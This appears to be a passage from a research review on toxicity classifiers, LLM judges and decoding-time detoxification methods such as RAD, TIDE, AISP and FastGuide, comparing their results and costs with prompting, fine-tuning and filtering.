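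In the HELM benchmark, new scores changed the share of toxic output for 13 of 37 models. Because the models had similar shares, this shifted 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place.

Rescoring only the continuations creates a further error. Many prompts that the dataset labels "toxic" no longer count as toxic, and they lead to milder continuations. If researchers keep the old labels, a model's results after "toxic" prompts look better than they would if prompts and continuations were scored at the same time. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish their generated texts with the date of scoring, and that later papers rescore those texts.

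That remedy will stop working when the service shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw processed requests for access only until February 2026, so only existing users can still rescore old text. It offers no help with moving to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed the literature to find out how much depends on the service. They identified 241 papers that use or study it:

| Use of Perspective API | Papers |
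|---|---|
| Baseline for other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering or preparing training data | 29 |
| Criticism of the service itself | 18 |

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the field's evidence became circular because the same service, Perspective, labelled datasets, filtered training text and graded the resulting models. A model that avoids harmless mentions of gay people can then score well at every stage. The circularity is clearest in TRACE, whose token weights come from Perspective's scores. Hartmann and colleagues also name DExperts as an example, but its guide models learned from human votes on Civil Comments. Its overlap with Perspective is less direct, and lies in the kind of labels and instructions that Jigsaw used for both.

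They also object that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity combines rudeness with the likelihood that people will leave the discussion, while its instructions let raters label a comment toxic for either reason alone. They add that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. This hardly affects 20-token continuations, but the service could miss an insult near the end of a long one.

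Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the scores to preserve a reference point. The datasets include RealToxicityPrompts, Civil Comments and Wikipedia comments. The archive lists identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets.

Researchers can use the archive to check how closely a new classifier matches Perspective on known text, but the archive cannot score the output of a new steering method. A classifier trained on the archived scores to imitate Perspective would also copy its biases, and it might fail on steered text in particular. Hartmann and colleagues want the archive used only for historical comparison.

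They propose ten requirements for a replacement, five technical and five about governance. Each version should stay available under a fixed name, with a clear statement of what it measures and separate results for every language. It should account for who is speaking to whom, since the same word can be a slur or a friendly greeting. The score should reflect how much people agree about a text, and independent auditors should be able to inspect the labels and the model. Affected communities should help define toxicity, and funding should come from several institutions. No tool should both label the training data and grade the models built from it, a rule that applies directly to steering.

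None of the available classifiers meets all these conditions. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and, according to its documentation, scores swearing as toxic regardless of intent. If the guide was also trained on Jigsaw's comments, grading with Detoxify therefore does little to remove the bias they share. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its underlying model can change, as Perspective's did.

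### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a general language model to rate toxicity. *TriEval* (2026) does so because Perspective's scores can change between versions. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, used one to measure severity, which Perspective doesn't do. It compared several small models with human ratings and chose Gemma 3 4B over GPT-4.1-nano, which had done better but cost about ten times as much.

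A language model used as a judge can follow a written definition of toxicity, and one with downloadable weights won't change without notice. But its labels depend on the prompt. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), assigning different personality types to four models changed their hate-speech labels, and on one dataset nearly all the models disagreed with the reference labels more than 70% of the time. Anyone who uses such a judge has to publish the exact prompt and the model's version.

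*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) reports early results for three small models tested on 60 language varieties. Agreement with human ratings was 49%, while "dialectal consistency" was 96%. The consistency figure is easy to misread because it only compares accuracy on a standard language with accuracy on its dialects. A model that judged half the sentences correctly in each variety would score as perfectly consistent, even if it got different sentences right each time.

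Newer judges agree with people more often, though they don't clearly beat specialised classifiers. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used GPT-5-mini to label about 7,800 machine-written texts that people had already rated. It matched 86.4% of the human labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts found with the share of flagged texts that are hateful, was 0.865, compared with 0.864 for TweetHate, an older classifier.

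Most of the judge's errors were harmless texts labeled hateful (748, compared with 270 hateful texts labeled harmless). Its F1 score also varied by the group the text was about, from 0.959 for Christians to 0.761 for Black people and 0.754 for Asian people. The texts differed between groups, so some of this variation could come from harder examples.

Wang and Song avoided that problem by changing only the name of the group. They used 421 sentence templates, each with versions for seven groups, and tested four current models from Chinese companies. All four were more than 95% accurate overall. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

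The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike, but described the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Such explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer, but they followed a pattern. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, it described the statement as personal, but described it as an attack on a protected group when the template named another group.

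Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. Because the definition did not mention immigrants, Hy4 began to miss more hate against them, and the gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

Older classifiers suppressed harmless mentions of minorities. A classifier with Hy4's gap, used as a guide, would instead let through insults against women that it would block if they targeted other groups. A grader with the same gap would miss those insults too, so the steering would appear to have worked.

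## When is steering at decoding time worth using with current models?

Most experiments on steering used GPT-2, which anyone can download and which was never trained to follow instructions. Many current models are trained to follow instructions, so users can ask them for civil text. Companies also often offer these models only as a hosted service that takes in and returns text.

### What a guide needs from the base model

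GeDi, DExperts and RAD change the base model's next-token probabilities before the program picks each token. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer has these probabilities. Some hosted services return them for only a few of the most likely tokens, and the program then has to send a new request for every token because it must choose the token itself. Other services return none, so these methods can't be used with them. PPLM needs the model's gradients and internal vectors, which hosted services normally withhold.

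A second obstacle is vocabulary, which often ties a trained guide to one model family. Wang and colleagues describe methods that work at generation time as usable with most GPT-type language models, which is true of the arithmetic but often not of the guide. When Saglam and Kalogerias tested newer models, they left out GeDi and DExperts because the available versions relied on components made for GPT-2. RAD could be transferred because its reward model takes text as input.

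Guides also need labelled examples, though a few hundred comments may be enough, and extra computation at every token.

### How much toxicity is left to remove

Instruction training already removes much of the toxicity, as Zhang and colleagues showed for Llama 3.1 8B. Saglam and Kalogerias tested models that had no safety training, using three collections of prompts: sentence openings from Wikipedia (BOLD), questions designed to provoke harmful answers (AttaQ), and the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of three continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

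| Prompts | GPT-2 Large | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| AttaQ | 7.2% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, challenging | 63.9% | 58.8% | 61.7% | 29.5% |

On ordinary prompts, even a model without safety training produced almost no toxic text for a guide to remove. On the challenging prompts, Llama was hardly less toxic than GPT-2. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 makes the three continuations very similar, so more varied sampling would give higher toxicity figures.

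### Asking for a civil rewrite

For rewriting, the simplest alternative to a guide is a prompt. *GPT-DETOX* prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to replace only the offensive words. Some versions of the prompt also included up to ten example rewrites, chosen at random, for sharing a rude word with the input, or for having a similar meaning. The test used 671 sentences from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences that people had paired with civil versions.

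| System | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaGeDi | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| BART trained on ParaDetox pairs | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction only | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5, ten examples of similar meaning | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5, best of all prompts by J | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Human rewrites | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

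By these measures, prompting with examples preserved far more of the meaning than ParaGeDi and produced more fluent text. But 1% of ParaGeDi's outputs were toxic, compared with 7% for prompting. This difference may be partly due to the grader, which was a RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw's data, like the classifier that picks ParaGeDi's final sentence.

The score of 0.89 deserves little weight because the program generated 16 rewrites of each sentence with different prompts, kept the one with the highest J, and then reported J. In the Russian contest, the same kind of selection raised the automatic score but left the human score unchanged. Human rewrites also score below every version of GPT-3.5 here, which suggests that J is a poor guide to differences at this level.

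### Training on pairs of sentences

If enough pairs of toxic and civil sentences exist, a model can learn to rewrite toxic text directly. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes TextDetox 2025, a contest in 15 languages. Teams received 400 training pairs for each of nine languages and none for the other six. The final test had 600 toxic sentences per language.

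The contest used sentences that could be rewritten. For Japanese, an annotator considered 3,488 candidates and rewrote 600. Most of the others were toxic throughout, with no civil content to keep. For French, a Llama model screened the candidates from Reddit and rejected about half of the highly toxic ones. The contest therefore provides little evidence about sentences whose message is the insult itself.

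*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) lists baselines that copied the input, deleted rude words, translated the text into English and back, ran a multilingual model called mT0, or prompted a large language model. None of them used guided decoding. The paper's own entry, GemDetox, ranked first by the automatic scores, also without using a guide at each token.

GemDetox is a version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Dang and D'Elia trained small added matrices, about 0.55% of the model's size, and left the original weights unchanged. They used about 18,000 training pairs, many of them machine translations or the model's own rewrites. The prompt marks the rude words, includes three similar examples and lists four steps: find the toxic words, work out the meaning, rewrite the sentence and check the result.

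The automatic score multiplies style, similarity and fluency, as J does, but also compares each output with a human rewrite. The organisers later rescored the entries with a Llama model they had trained on human preferences.

| System | Nine languages with pairs, automatic | Six languages without pairs, automatic | Nine languages, Llama judge | Six languages, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | – | – | 0.820 | 0.828 |
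| GemDetox | 0.685 | 0.643 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| mT0 | 0.675 | 0.572 | 0.768 | – |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 0.637 | 0.579 | – | 0.662 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.536 | 0.510 | – | – |

With the Llama judge, GemDetox fell to third place in both groups, counting the human rewrites as an entry. It came close to the human rewrites in the nine languages with training pairs, but not in the other six.

Model size seems to explain much of GemDetox's success. The paper's summary lists gains of 0.081 from the examples in the prompt and 0.088 from the step-by-step instructions, but both are relative to a model with 4 billion parameters and no examples, so they include the effect of moving to 12 billion. On the smaller model, adding examples raised the score by 0.022 for languages with pairs and lowered it by 0.015 for the others. Adding the step-by-step instructions to the larger model raised the score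 by only 0.007.

GemDetox also generates three candidates and keeps the one with the highest joint score. Computing that score requires a human rewrite of the same sentence, which a system in actual use would not have. The contest's test data didn't include human rewrites either, according to Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, so it is unclear how GemDetox chose among candidates in the final round.

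Lai-Lopez and colleagues' entry uses a classifier only on finished sentences. The program first marks rude words from a list. They then use an mT0 model, already tuned for detoxification and trained further for their entry, to rewrite the sentence. If the classifier gives the result a toxicity probability above 0.5, the model rewrites it again. They report a score of 0.612 and ninth place. The mT0 baseline averages 0.634 over the 15 languages, so if their score is an average over the same languages, the marking, extra training and second pass did not help.

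### Languages with few examples

GemDetox did worst in languages with little available text. Dang and D'Elia read 150 outputs per language and found about 30% of the Amharic ones ungrammatical or meaningless. Deleting listed words scored higher than GemDetox in Amharic (0.461 against 0.446) and in Tatar (0.573 against 0.556). *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) attributes these results to the use of one multilingual model for all languages, and introduces a system made for Tatar.

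Guided decoding might help in these languages, because a guide can learn from single labelled sentences instead of pairs. For most of the nine languages with 400 pairs, the contest's organisers also published 5,000 sentences labelled toxic or non-toxic. But a guide can't make up for a base model that writes Amharic badly, and neither of these two entries tested a guide.

### Changing the prompt's embeddings

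For continuation, TIDE, the method of Saglam and Kalogerias, changes the prompt's embeddings and leaves the next-token probabilities alone. It needs no gradients, because it estimates the best direction by trial. Let $X$ be the prompt's embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity score of the continuation. The program adds random noise $U_i$, scaled by a small number $\mu$, generates a continuation for each of $N$ noisy prompts, and computes

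$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Weights in this average are positive for noise that makes the continuation more toxic and negative for noise that makes it less toxic, so a step in the direction of $-g$ should lower toxicity. The changes are so small that each embedding still corresponds to its original token, so the text of the prompt stays the same.

The next table compares TIDE with RAD at a guidance strength of 75, on the challenging prompts.

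| Model | Method | Average maximum toxicity | Average toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.572 | 0.475 | 61.7% | 3.5 | – |
| | RAD | 0.194 | 0.150 | 9.8% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| | TIDE | 0.184 | 0.164 | 6.0% | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 0.341 | 0.278 | 29.5% | 4.3 | – |
| | RAD | 0.146 | 0.112 | 6.7% | 5.3 | 1.2 |
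| | TIDE | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.3% | 4.2 | 2.9 |

On Llama, TIDE and RAD are almost equal in toxicity and fluency, but TIDE takes nine times as long on average. A few difficult prompts account for much of that, since TIDE's median time is 3.3 seconds. On Qwen, TIDE's text is noticeably more fluent. TIDE's clearest advantage is that a smaller share of prompts get a toxic continuation, but this is the measure it optimises, because it stops when the score falls below 0.5. RAD's average toxicity is slightly lower on both models.

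Perspective scores are used both to steer TIDE and to evaluate it, so Saglam and Kalogerias also rescored the texts with Detoxify. They compared TIDE with RAD at the RAD strength that gave the most similar perplexity. On Llama, the average maximum toxicity was 0.123 for TIDE and 0.127 for RAD. On Qwen, it was 0.091 for TIDE and 0.237 for RAD, but the matching RAD strength there was only 10.

Continuations vary more at a temperature of 1, so TIDE generates eight for each version of the prompt and averages their scores. Over 25 continuations per prompt, TIDE lowered Qwen's average maximum toxicity from 0.589 to 0.233, while RAD lowered it to 0.481 at its highest tested strength of 100. But each TIDE step at this temperature takes 72 continuations. Even at low temperature, TIDE generates about 54 continuations for an average prompt on Llama. The baselines do not include filtering with that much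 computation.

TIDE needs a toxicity scorer that someone has to train, although the paper's title promises detoxification without "Training or Learning Anything". TIDE also needs access to the input embeddings, which hosted services that accept only text don't offer.

### Guidance by human preference

The idea of a guide has spread beyond toxicity. Wang and colleagues' survey lists DExperts under contrastive decoding, along with methods that compare a model's own predictions under different conditions. Some compare predictions under two opposite prompts to make the model's answers safer. Others compare predictions with and without a document to keep the answers close to the source.

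Other researchers replace the toxicity classifier with a reward model, which scores how much people would like an answer. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tested this on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. One of its baselines, ARGS, adds the reward to the logits at every token, much like RAD. In all twelve combinations of model, reward model and dataset, ARGS got a lower reward than choosing the best of 1,024 finished answers. Kanai and colleagues attribute this to their reward models, which had learned from complete answers and were unsuited to scoring single tokens. Dathathri and colleagues' sentiment classifier had failed on fragments in the same way.

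Their own method, AISP, scores only complete answers. It adds random noise to the internal vector from which the model computes its logits, at every position, and generates 32 answers. It then shifts the centre of the noise towards the answers with the highest rewards:

$$u_t \leftarrow \sum_{i} w_i\,v_t^{(i)}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\big(r_i/\lambda - \text{penalty}_i\big)$$

Here $v_t^{(i)}$ is the noise at position $t$ of answer $i$, $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and the penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. A small $\lambda$ gives nearly all the weight to the best answer. After 32 rounds, the program returns the best of the 1,024 answers it has generated.

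AISP improves on choosing the best of many ordinary answers, but only modestly for a method that generates so many answers itself. With Llama 3 8B and a reward model called UltraRM, it reached an average reward of −1.39 on one dataset and −2.45 on another, compared with −2.38 and −2.62 for the best of 1,024 ordinary answers. On the first dataset, GPT-4 preferred AISP's answers in 51% of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 42%. On the second, it preferred each in 41%. Over all twelve combinations, AISP won nine, tied two and lost one.

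Updating the noise adds little time. A round of 32 answers took 7.75 seconds with AISP and 7.68 seconds without it. But AISP must run its rounds one after another, while ordinary answers can all be generated at once. When Kanai and colleagues used smaller rounds and processed several prompts together, AISP took 37% longer per prompt than choosing among 32 ordinary answers, or 8% longer if they first sorted the prompts by length.

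### Guiding a text that fills in all at once

Diffusion language models don't write from left to right. They start with a fixed number of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, build on a form of guidance that suits such models. At each step, the program fills in all the remaining blanks provisionally, scores the full text with a reward model and uses the gradient to adjust the logits at each blank:

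$$\ell_{\text{guided}} = \ell_{\text{base}} + r$$

The reward model therefore scores a provisional full text instead of a fragment. But computing the gradient requires a backward pass through the reward model, just as PPLM requires one through the base model, and in principle the gradient has to be recalculated after every new token.

FastGuide saves most of this work. It picks the eight blanks where the model's predictions are most certain and calculates the guidance $r$ once for all of them. It then fills them one at a time, and after each token it recomputes the base model's logits only at nearby positions. If no token at a blank reaches a probability of 0.5, FastGuide leaves that blank for a later step.

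Thaker and colleagues found that reusing the guidance did little harm, but reusing the base model's logits did a lot. Two words proposed at the same time may each fit separately but clash when used together, and guidance makes such clashes more common. At least one clash occurred for 58% of prompts without guidance and 90% with it.

The tests used general prompt collections covering coding, mathematics, instructions and safety, so the results do not measure toxicity directly. Every method generated four answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The table shows the results for Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters. A separate language model graded quality from 1 to 5.

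| Test | Method | Reward | Quality | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | No guidance | 1.52 | 3.97 | 10.8 |
| | Full guidance | 2.53 | 4.05 | 37.3 |
| | FastGuide | 2.08 | 4.02 | 9.6 |
| RM-Bench | No guidance | 4.41 | 4.06 | 6.3 |
| | Full guidance | 5.42 | 4.15 | 22.9 |
| | FastGuide | 4.70 | 4.04 | 6.2 |
| Reward-Bench-2 | No guidance | 2.60 | 4.18 | 5.5 |
| | Full guidance | 3.39 | 4.23 | 20.4 |
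| | FastGuide | 3.25 | 4.19 | 7.3 |

On Dream and a second model, FastGuide was 2.8 to 4.4 times faster than full guidance, and its reward stayed within 0.75 points. It took about as long as choosing among four unguided answers and earned a higher reward. However, the separate judge rated those two methods almost equally, so much of FastGuide's gain in reward may be specific to the reward model.

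### When a guide is worth its cost

The best argument for guidance is flexibility. An operator can set its strength for each request, using none for a novelist and a high value for a children's service, and can restore the original model by removing the guide, whereas training with DPO or on UniDetox's texts changes the weights for every user. When the definition of unacceptable language changes, an operator can replace the guide within hours without changing the base model. However, the same method can also steer a model towards toxic text.

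However, a prompt can now achieve much of the same effect, is as easy to change and remove, and doesn't require token probabilities, labelled data or a shared vocabulary. In rewriting, prompts and training on sentence pairs also preserve more of the meaning, because the model choosing the words has both the source sentence and the instruction. A guide model like ParaGeDi's receives neither, and it amplifies its own biases when the steering is strong.

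Where prompting isn't enough, the remaining rival is a filter on finished text. If a share $q$ of drafts fails the filter, the model writes $1/(1-q)$ drafts on average for each one that passes. A guide that adds a share $c$ to the computation, and whose drafts always pass, therefore costs less when

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

RAD adds an estimated 3% to the computation of a model with 65 billion parameters, so a filter takes less computation than RAD if it rejects fewer than about 3% of drafts. GeDi adds 58% on GPT-2 XL, which puts the limit at 37%. On ordinary prompts like those in BOLD, the rejection rate for Llama 3.1 8B is far below either limit, so a filter takes less computation. On the challenging prompts, a guide may well take less, especially at low temperature, where a second draft is likely to repeat the first. A guide also lets a program display each word immediately, while a filter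 has to wait for the end of the text.

Token-level guidance therefore has a fairly narrow use. It makes most sense for someone who runs a large model with downloadable weights and no instruction training, expects many hostile prompts, and already has a small guide model whose vocabulary matches the large model's.
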